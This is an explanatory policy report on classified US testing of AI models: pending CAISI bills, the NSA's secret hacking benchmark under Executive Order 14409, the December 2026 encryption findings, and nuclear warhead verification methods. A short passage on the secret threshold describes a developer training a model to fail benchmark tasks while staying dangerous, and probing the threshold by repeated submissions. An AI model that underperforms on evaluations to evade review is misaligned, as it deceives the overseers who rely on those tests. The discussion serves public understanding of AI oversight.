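The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write CAISI into law, raise its yearly funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The full House and Senate would still have to pass the bill.

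A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for CAISI and have it license private organizations to audit models. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July, and most Democrats objected to a provision that would override state laws. Licensed auditors could check a company's safeguards and procedures, but when assessing nuclear weapons risks, they would face the same obstacle as the developer's own staff.

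Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program that includes classified tests, and would forbid developers of the most advanced models to release them without taking part. The department already employs the nuclear specialists, so it would no longer need CAISI as a go-between for nuclear tests. Some members of the House have separately discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because Commerce's task of promoting business can conflict with safety. Congress has not passed the senators' bill, and classified testing remains voluntary for developers.

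## NSA's secret benchmark for hacking ability

Those bills are still pending in Congress, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, already governs one kind of classified testing. Section 3 of the order gives NSA the lead role in judging which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. Any developer whose model might qualify can join the program, and the qualifying score is secret.

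### What section 3 provides

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the program: the Treasury secretary, the director of NSA, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had to build a classified benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) and design a voluntary framework for getting models from developers. A model that passes the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

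The order does not describe the tests. In a hacking benchmark, testers typically give a model a flawed program or a simulated company network and record how far it gets. CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 this way with a 32-step attack. NSA could make its tests more realistic by drawing on its experience breaking into foreign networks, which would be a good reason to classify them.

Section 3 of the order calls for building the benchmark, determining the threshold and sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate". It then leaves "such a determination" to the director of NSA, who must consult CISA and White House advisers, but does not specify which determination. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the phrase to mean that the director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. In his letter about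 CAISI's halted reports, Senator Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers. The phrase fits setting the threshold at least as well, since the paragraph's only earlier use of "determine" is in "determine the threshold".

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let organizations with important computers to protect find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get hold of the model. In the same order, Trump tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

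Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to partners, though many news reports describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, and the public might wait until November. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could give the government only a week of access and still be within the framework.

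### What developers get in return

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk means the danger that someone with legitimate access, such as a government contractor, steals the model. The requirement about use may matter most with NSA, because the agency breaks into foreign networks and could use an unreleased hacking model for that as well as test it. The order does not state whether NSA may use a submitted model for its own operations.

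These protections depend on the agreements that put them into effect. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if NSA mishandled a model, the developer would need a contract or another law to sue under.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that if several developers give federal agencies sensitive details of their models, the government's systems become a more attractive target for thieves. Participating companies may also face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own red teams found. CAISI's testers received similar information when they examined Anthropic's safeguards, but CAISI, unlike the NSA, has no hacking operations of its own to support.

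### The limits of "voluntary"

Section 3 ends by saying that it cannot be used to authorize a mandatory license, permit or advance clearance for new AI models, but the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which developers deciding whether to volunteer a model would have noticed.

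Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objects that the designation is not voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that a developer can refuse only the next step, which is handing over access. The developer might not learn the result, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

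Koopman's objection applies best to models already on sale, which NSA can test as a customer without asking anyone. For an unreleased model, NSA normally needs the developer's help even to run the benchmark. But if the developer refuses and releases the model, the government may designate it after customers have come to depend on it. The order attaches no penalty to designation, so the pressure on developers to cooperate comes from what officials might do afterwards under other laws.

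### The August framework

The White House presented the finished framework to the industry on August 4, 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part and agreed to the arrangement. A person familiar with the meetings told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework itself. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration did not intend to publish the document and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

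The order makes the benchmark secret but does not require secrecy for the framework, which covers matters such as who qualifies as a trusted partner and how the government must protect a developer's model. Officials could have published those rules without revealing any tests. Axios noted that even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan reports that it covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though one of her sources said it did not clearly define the last two terms. The order mentions only hacking, but this definition would cover national security risks in general, so it might extend to nuclear knowledge, although nobody has reported that it does. Unlike the order's definition, it would also leave out open-weight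 models.

Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models. The omission is odd on security grounds because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. It matters less for Chinese models, which CAISI already tests once they are public. The larger gap is in unreleased American open-weight models, for which a 30-day warning would be most useful.

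Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Axios had reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the review would also affect companies' internal use of unreleased models, which earlier proposals mostly ignored. It is unclear whether the government or the developers own the environments, and therefore who would hold the weights.

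NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were participating in the program, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that NSA and CAISI already had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, but CISA, one of NSA's partners in building the benchmark, did not.

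Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the framework's secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by September 3, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticizing the lack of detail. CBS News reported a week later that the White House had still not released the framework. The suit does not appear to have changed this by early December, when the administration was still keeping its review of models largely secret. A court is more likely to order the release of the framework than of the benchmark, because judges rarely make the government disclose properly classified information.

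### The case for a secret threshold

As with NNSA's questions, keeping the benchmark out of training makes it more reliable. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them, so that it scored below the threshold but remained just as dangerous on other problems. A model that had accidentally memorized published solutions would look more capable than it was.

Secrecy also protects what NSA knows about hacking. Hickok, who is generally critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If adversaries could see a test built around a certain kind of flaw, they would learn that NSA knows about it. A foreign intelligence service could then stop using that flaw, or look for it in American computers.

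These arguments for secrecy are stronger for the test questions than for the threshold. Schools publish a syllabus and a pass mark but keep the exam paper secret. NSA could similarly announce that a model becomes covered when it can, for example, take over a well-defended company network without help, while hiding the networks it uses for the test. If a developer responded by making its model actually worse at such attacks, the threshold would have done some good.

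Publishing the threshold would still show foreign states how much danger the government tolerates, and would let developers aim just below that level to avoid a review.

Even a secret threshold leaks a little each time NSA decides about a model. Suppose a developer scores its own models from 0 to 100 on a private hacking test that roughly tracks NSA's benchmark. It learns that a model scoring 50 is not covered and that one scoring 90 is, so the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 40 points. If it could then submit a model from the middle of the remaining range each time, every answer would halve the uncertainty. After *n* more answers, the range would be

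40 / 2ⁿ

points wide, or 1.25 points after five. The developer would never have seen a question.

The framework may make this harder. Nolan reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A developer that launches four major models a year would need more than a year to get five answers, and its scores would not fall conveniently in the middle of the range. Late testing also makes problems more expensive to fix and gives the company more reason to dispute the result.

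### The case against

A developer that receives an unfavorable decision has no obvious way to show that NSA made a mistake. Benchmarks often contain errors, such as a task with an unintended shortcut or a fault in the simulated network that makes an attack much easier than it would be in reality. Outside researchers regularly find such errors in public benchmarks, but only the few people with access to a secret benchmark can check it.

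Hickok contrasts the program with the approval of drugs and vehicles, for which the government publishes criteria, invites comments and keeps records that courts and experts can examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Smaller companies and researchers can't tell whether NSA applies the threshold consistently. She also fears the government could use the program to favor some companies, and doubts that an NSA examination will persuade foreign governments to trust a model.

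The comparison with drugs is limited because a published hacking test might contain a usable attack, whereas a published drug trial doesn't help anyone make a more harmful drug. But Congress and the Government Accountability Office have staff with clearances, so they could inspect the benchmark without making it public.

Other critics think the government is deciding too much in private, but they disagree about what should replace the program. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organization, who calls the program a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Thierer would prefer the government to decide less, while Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to do the work in the open.

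### Outside assessors

Mingyan Liu makes a more specific proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is that the Pentagon should appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. She objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

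Liu's candidate assessors are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the program through which agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessment.

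She also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners. This would be the easier change, because the qualifications need not reveal anything about hacking methods.

Another layer of review would take time and money, though Liu argues that the cost is manageable because the centers already have contracts, facilities and technical staff. Time may be the harder constraint, since the government has at most 30 days with each model. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark once or twice a year instead of repeating every model's tests.

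Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark with NSA, whose director must also consult several other officials. Consulting other offices does not verify the benchmark, however, particularly when they have less technical expertise than NSA. The proposed assessors are also independent mainly of the developers. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies in charge as an advantage, but a center that relies on the Pentagon for its budget may hesitate to tell NSA that its benchmark is faulty. Assessors could reduce that pressure by also reporting to Congress.

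### Mythos and the classified systems

Mythos demonstrated its hacking ability to NSA at about the time Trump signed the order. Senator Warner claimed that the model had broken into almost all classified systems within hours, but the unnamed official confirmed to the Associated Press only that it had found vulnerabilities.

A model could find many vulnerabilities by reading a system's source code without having broken into the system. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let someone do what the system's owner wants to prevent. To exploit it, an attacker has to get access to the machine, write code that reliably triggers the flaw, and avoid any active defenses. The first successful exploit may only give the attacker an ordinary user's account, so they often need further flaws to reach anything valuable.

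Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an outsider would first have to get onto the network, perhaps with the help of an employee or an infected device. If NSA placed Mythos inside the network at the start, the test may have shown what an intruder could do once inside, but not how the intruder would get in.

It is also hard to know how much of the result to credit to Mythos, because a weaker model or a competent human team might also have broken into old, poorly maintained systems. In their letter asking the administration to lift the June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". To separate the model's ability from the systems' weakness, NSA would need to run other models on the same systems under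 the same conditions, and it has not said whether it did.

Even a carefully designed test of this kind would make a poor benchmark, because NSA should fix the flaws as soon as it learns of them, and the next model would then face a harder target. A simulated network stays the same, so testers can use it to compare models over several years.

The results of the Mythos tests were themselves the testing agency's secrets. NNSA could conceal the correct answers to its tests and still give Anthropic a rating of the model. In the Mythos tests, each correct answer described a weakness in a classified American network, and a complete set would have been a plan for attacking those networks. Even the overall score was sensitive, because Warner's one sentence revealed to foreign governments that the systems had serious weaknesses, though not where they were.

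Anthropic could therefore learn little from the tests to help it improve its safeguards. NSA could tell the company that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, which Anthropic already knew, but sharing an example might expose a system that had not been fixed. The prompts were probably just as secret, since a model has to see a system's code or explore its network to find the flaws. It is not publicly known where Mythos ran during the tests, or whether the Anthropic engineers who reportedly worked in NSA's offices that June could see the results.

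NSA could pass on some findings without saying where it found them. If a flaw was in a commercial product, the agency could report it to the manufacturer. The June order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with NSA's help, to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. But a repair takes time to reach every user, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. NSA might also want to keep a flaw secret to use it against someone else.

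### The encryption findings of December 2026

The most serious disagreement over secrecy so far concerns encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of computation. A model that found a shortcut to solving one of these problems would threaten every system that relies on it, however well written the system's software is.

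In July Anthropic was still publishing such work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used standard cipher. Neither affected systems in use at the time, so the company could publish the details without putting anyone at immediate risk.

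It handled the later findings very differently. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses did not pose an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

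On December 2, in the week before the announcement, NSA urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton then called on AI companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes that September agreement as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

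VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling NSA and CAISI since the summer about faster-than-expected progress. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The government's response is less well documented than the discoveries. The *New York Times* reported on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter, that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the article. Reuters then reported that Google had also paused and that NSA was considering permanent rules, in a story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing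 restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and reported them to the government | On record, in the companies' joint statement |
| Both are adding safeguards to keep their models from developing attacks on common encryption | On record, in the same statement |
| NSA asked developers to pause code-breaking research | Unnamed sources, in the *Times* and Reuters; VandeHei also reports it, without naming a source |
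| Google's work came almost to a standstill in November | Two unnamed sources, in Reuters |
| NSA is weighing security clearances and a right to see findings first | Two unnamed sources, in Reuters |
| The administration "rejected or pulled back several models" | VandeHei, who names no source, models or companies |

The claim about rejected models would matter most for the order's promise that the program is voluntary. VandeHei compares NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The models that officials pulled back could include Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were publicly withdrawn in June. No rejected model is publicly known, and it is unclear what a rejection would involve. NSA might have advised a company to wait, or officials might have threatened to use another law. Either way, a company that depends on the government's goodwill could find it hard to refuse.

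The date of the pause is uncertain too. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. Wheatley (2026) repeats this in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* but also writes that the order to stop came only in the week of the public warning. The earlier date fits better with the *Times* report that NSA had made the request weeks before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming government involvement when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work happens and who sees the results.

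### Clearances for mathematicians

Reuters' two sources said NSA has shared proposed rules with AI companies. The rules would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption, and let NSA see significant discoveries first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

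With such rules, NSA wants to control who else can see secret information that the companies produced, whereas in the nuclear tests NNSA brought its own secrets to a company's model and tried to keep them from the company. The closest legal parallel is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, but no equivalent statute covers cryptography. Outside the nuclear field, the government normally classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it would need the companies' agreement or some other legal basis to classify their mathematics.

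A clearance requirement would exclude many researchers, because American AI companies employ specialists from all over the world. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One source cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, while the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The companies made a similar argument in their joint statement but didn't mention a pause. They cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

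The case for a pause depends on how soon others would catch up and how well the companies can protect their findings. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. If a thief could get a finished attack years before anyone else would discover it, a pause would protect the public while organizations replace their encryption. But a pause gains very little time if a rival is three months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption until the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer.

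A first look would also give NSA an advantage in spying. The agency protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could exploit a newly discovered weakness in the months before anyone repaired it. Wheatley quotes Soghoian as saying of NSA, "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Requiring NSA to warn affected organizations by a fixed date would partly address his concern, but no such deadline has appeared in the reports of its proposals.

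## How states have measured nuclear warheads without revealing their design

Since the 1980s, weapons scientists have worked on how to inspect a nuclear warhead without learning its secrets, a problem that resembles classified AI testing. The inspector comes from another state or an international agency, and the state that owns the warhead is called the host.

Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to examine individual warheads, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Otherwise the host country could send a container of scrap metal to be destroyed and keep the warhead. Inspectors must be confident that a closed container holds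 a real warhead without learning anything about how it is built. The host also has a legal reason to keep the design secret, because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

### The information barrier

Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays. Measuring them from outside a container can reveal how much plutonium is inside and which isotopes, or varieties of the element, it contains. States with nuclear weapons often treat such readings as secret. An information barrier is equipment that takes the readings but releases only an agreed answer. Typically, the detector and its computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspector sees a green or red light, which conveys at most one bit of information.

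One way for the equipment to reach its answer is to check attributes, which are properties both sides have agreed a warhead or its parts should have. It might check whether an item contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds 2 kilograms. Inspectors can test the equipment with unclassified plutonium, and it doesn't have to store secret data between inspections.

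Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the weakness of attribute checks in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. If an item held 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold was 2, the host could remove nearly half and still get a green light. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the same three checks as a warhead part.

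The other way is to compare the item with a template, a recorded radiation "fingerprint" of an item that the inspector already trusts. The fingerprint can be crude. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System uses only 16 numbers, each for a different range of gamma-ray energy (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). The system is based on equipment that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) inside their containers.

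Templates are harder to cheat than attributes, but they work only if the first warhead is known to be genuine. Yan and Glaser suggest picking this "golden warhead" at random from weapons deployed on missiles, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defense. Both sides have to guard the secret template between inspections, because the inspector could learn about the design by reading it and the host could get fakes accepted by replacing it.

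### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector must each approve the equipment. In certification, the host checks that it will not leak secrets, including through side channels such as stray radio signals that carry data out of the cabinet. In authentication, the inspector checks that the equipment works as designed, that its results are real measurements, and that it has no trapdoors, which are hidden features that could turn the light green for a fake warhead.

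These checks interfere with each other. The host will probably keep the equipment between inspections, which gives it time to tamper with it. If the inspector brought the equipment, the host would have to allow a foreign computer next to its warhead. After a measurement the equipment may contain secret data, so the host has good reason not to let the inspector take it apart. Whichever side handled the equipment last could have altered it, and the other side may not be able to examine it for changes.

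Random selection reduces the risk of tampering by the host. If the host supplies ten identical machines and has tampered with one, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle, the host escapes detection only one time in ten. The American designers of an attribute system built between 2005 and 2008 applied a similar idea to its parts. They used ordinary commercial hardware and software, with blind buying and random selection, to make it hard to know in advance which part to sabotage.

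### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from weapons programs while it was still in secret forms. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the effort throughout, recounts it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The three parties considered verifying that items were warheads or warhead parts, but decided that this raised far greater security concerns and settled for monitoring the plutonium without establishing what the items were.

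The parties first looked for a measuring technique that could not reveal secrets. They found none, so they turned to measuring attributes behind an information barrier. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) describe the design, known as AVNG, in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. It checked for the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material, and a minimum mass that the parties had not yet agreed on.

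The designers removed everything the machine didn't need. It had no hard drives, its operators could control it only through simple switches, and it kept secret readings in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cut the power if anyone broke into the machine during a secret measurement.

A barrier that is always closed is hard to authenticate, as MacArthur (2000) observed, so the machine also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode they saw only yes or no. The measuring equipment received no signal showing which mode was on, so it presumably behaved the same way in both.

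American scientists built two prototypes and showed one to the other parties at Los Alamos in June 1999. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and the builders spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes privately through a one-way link that it could not use to tamper with the machine. Inspectors would still have to accept that the host knew more about a breakdown than they did.

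In 2002 the parties' working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. By then the effort had lost its political support. Shea writes that Russia and the United States had been close to a model agreement in November 2001, but that the new Bush and Putin administrations halted the initiative. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements.

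### A real pit at Los Alamos

The United States was also helping to pay for a storage facility at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia considered its mass and isotopic composition secret. On August 16, 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation at Los Alamos how an information barrier could allow the plutonium to be checked without revealing those secrets. Avens, Doyle and Mullen describe the event in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*.

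The machine tested for six attributes. Besides the three in the Trilateral design, it checked that the plutonium was old enough, roughly symmetrical, and not an oxide. The mass threshold was 500 grams. The US government had already declassified the fact that every American plutonium pit contains at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about American weapons from the threshold.

The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, then switched to secure mode and measured a weapon pit, which passed all six tests. They remeasured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode to show that the results were the same as before. The measurements revealed no classified information. This was easier than a real inspection because the Americans had built the machine, owned the pit and ran the test, and had no reason to present a fake.

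According to Yan and Glaser, Russia later decided to convert plutonium to unclassified forms before storing it at Mayak. That removed the need for a barrier but also made it impossible to verify whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

### The Russian machine at Sarov

Russian and American laboratories finished the AVNG after the Trilateral Initiative ended. Scientists at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the AVNG showed the correct lights for every plutonium source they measured. It also gave the correct result for an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It shut down as intended when the operators opened a door during secure operation.

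The scientists had four plutonium sources, but the day-by-day account lists measurements of only three. The fourth would have been the hardest to judge because its mass of 2 kilograms and isotopic ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the thresholds. The demonstration also didn't include a real weapon part. The operators imitated one by filling in a groove that marked a container as unclassified.

The American observers never entered the secure area. They followed the work by telephone from a conference room and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera at moments they chose. They also handed over objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. At one point they chose which source the operators would measure next.

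Such methods show when and where somebody made a video, but not what is inside a cabinet. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues accept that authentication generally cannot provide absolute confidence and recommend many partial checks instead. One check relied on the machine's layout. One computer detected whether a container was marked as secret, another took the measurements, and no data could pass from the first to the second. A program written to falsify results on the measuring computer would therefore have had no signal for when to do so, although it might have learned to recognize the reference sources by their radiation.

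### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway became the first nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states to research warhead inspection together. They invented two countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania, and practiced inspections between them. In the early exercises Norway played Torland. In June 2009 they first field-tested their jointly designed information barrier at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Norway has no plutonium pits, so the mock bomb, named Odin, contained two ordinary radioactive sources.

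The next exercise, in December 2010, went worse. British hosts received Norwegian inspectors at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds Britain's warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that security rules kept the hosts from handing over building plans or discussing how the warhead containers were made. The two sides misunderstood each other about what the building was for. The inspectors could not identify possible routes for smuggling material out, and fire and explosives regulations left them less time to work.

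Because they knew so little about the room where the radiation detector would operate, they also worried that the hosts could fool it. They never developed a suitable inspection plan. An information barrier protects the reading, but an inspector must also trust the room, the container and the seals. The two governments concluded that both sides should agree on clear procedures before any visit. They also suggested that a host could disclose some secrets, such as details of a building's physical protection, and then change its security arrangements to compensate.

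The barrier was a light, battery-powered box that checked whether plutonium was weapons-grade. In 2012 the partners tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams. They then improved its calculations and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They believed it worked in the laboratory but were still studying how to interpret its results for unknown items in the field.

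A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants' confidence in a dismantlement inspection was easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Information barriers record secret data and then hide it. In 2012 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret data, and developed it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In warhead verification, the statement is that an inspected item is the same as a trusted reference warhead.

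The method works somewhat like an X-ray, but with neutrons. A source fires neutrons through the item at an array of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly adds counts to each detector beforehand. These preloads form a negative of the expected picture, so if the measurement matches that picture, every detector ends with about the same total.

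Suppose that a detector would record 5,000 counts with nothing in the way, and both sides know this. The host knows that at one position 3,700 counts will come through a genuine warhead, so it preloads that detector with 1,300. At a position behind a thicker part, where only 900 would come through, it preloads 4,100. In general,

preload + expected count = 5,000

The inspector sees about 5,000 counts at every position, so the picture is blank. If the item is a fake that lets only 3,300 counts through at the first position, the total there is 4,600.

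Random variation could not plausibly explain a gap of 400. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The square root of 5,000 is about 71, so the total is more than five standard deviations below the mean. A genuine item would produce a total this low at a given position less than once in 100 million measurements.

The inspector learns nothing from measuring a genuine item, because they could have produced a list just like the inspection results without a warhead. They would only need to generate random numbers with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 71.

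The preloads must also vary randomly. If the host always put in exactly 1,300 counts, only the 3,700 from the warhead would vary, and the standard deviation would be 61 instead of 71. After enough repetitions, the inspector could square 61 and recover roughly 3,700. The host therefore creates the preload by exposing the detector to neutrons, so it varies naturally too. The variances then add up to 1,300 + 3,700 = 5,000, the same as at every other position.

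### How the inspector catches a dishonest host

A dishonest host could prepare a preload to suit the fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing at the last moment which of two supposedly identical sets of detectors will measure the reference warhead and which the inspected item. The table shows what happens at the position in the example.

| Item and preload | Preload | Counts through the item | Total |
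|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine item, honest preload | 1,300 | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| Fake, honest preload | 1,300 | 3,300 | 4,600 |
| Fake, preload made for the fake | 1,700 | 3,300 | 5,000 |
| Reference warhead, preload made for the fake | 1,700 | 3,700 | 5,400 |

A cheating host avoids detection only if the inspector happens to match each preload to the item it was made for, which has a probability of one half. If the two sides repeat the procedure with new detectors, the chance of avoiding detection five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

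The inspector must not see the preloads before the measurement, because anyone who knew that a detector started at 1,300 could subtract that from the final count and learn about the warhead's design. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest wrapping the detectors in black tape. They chose bubble detectors, in which neutrons turn tiny superheated drops into visible bubbles, because these have no electronics that either side could tamper with and a preloaded bubble should look the same as a new one.

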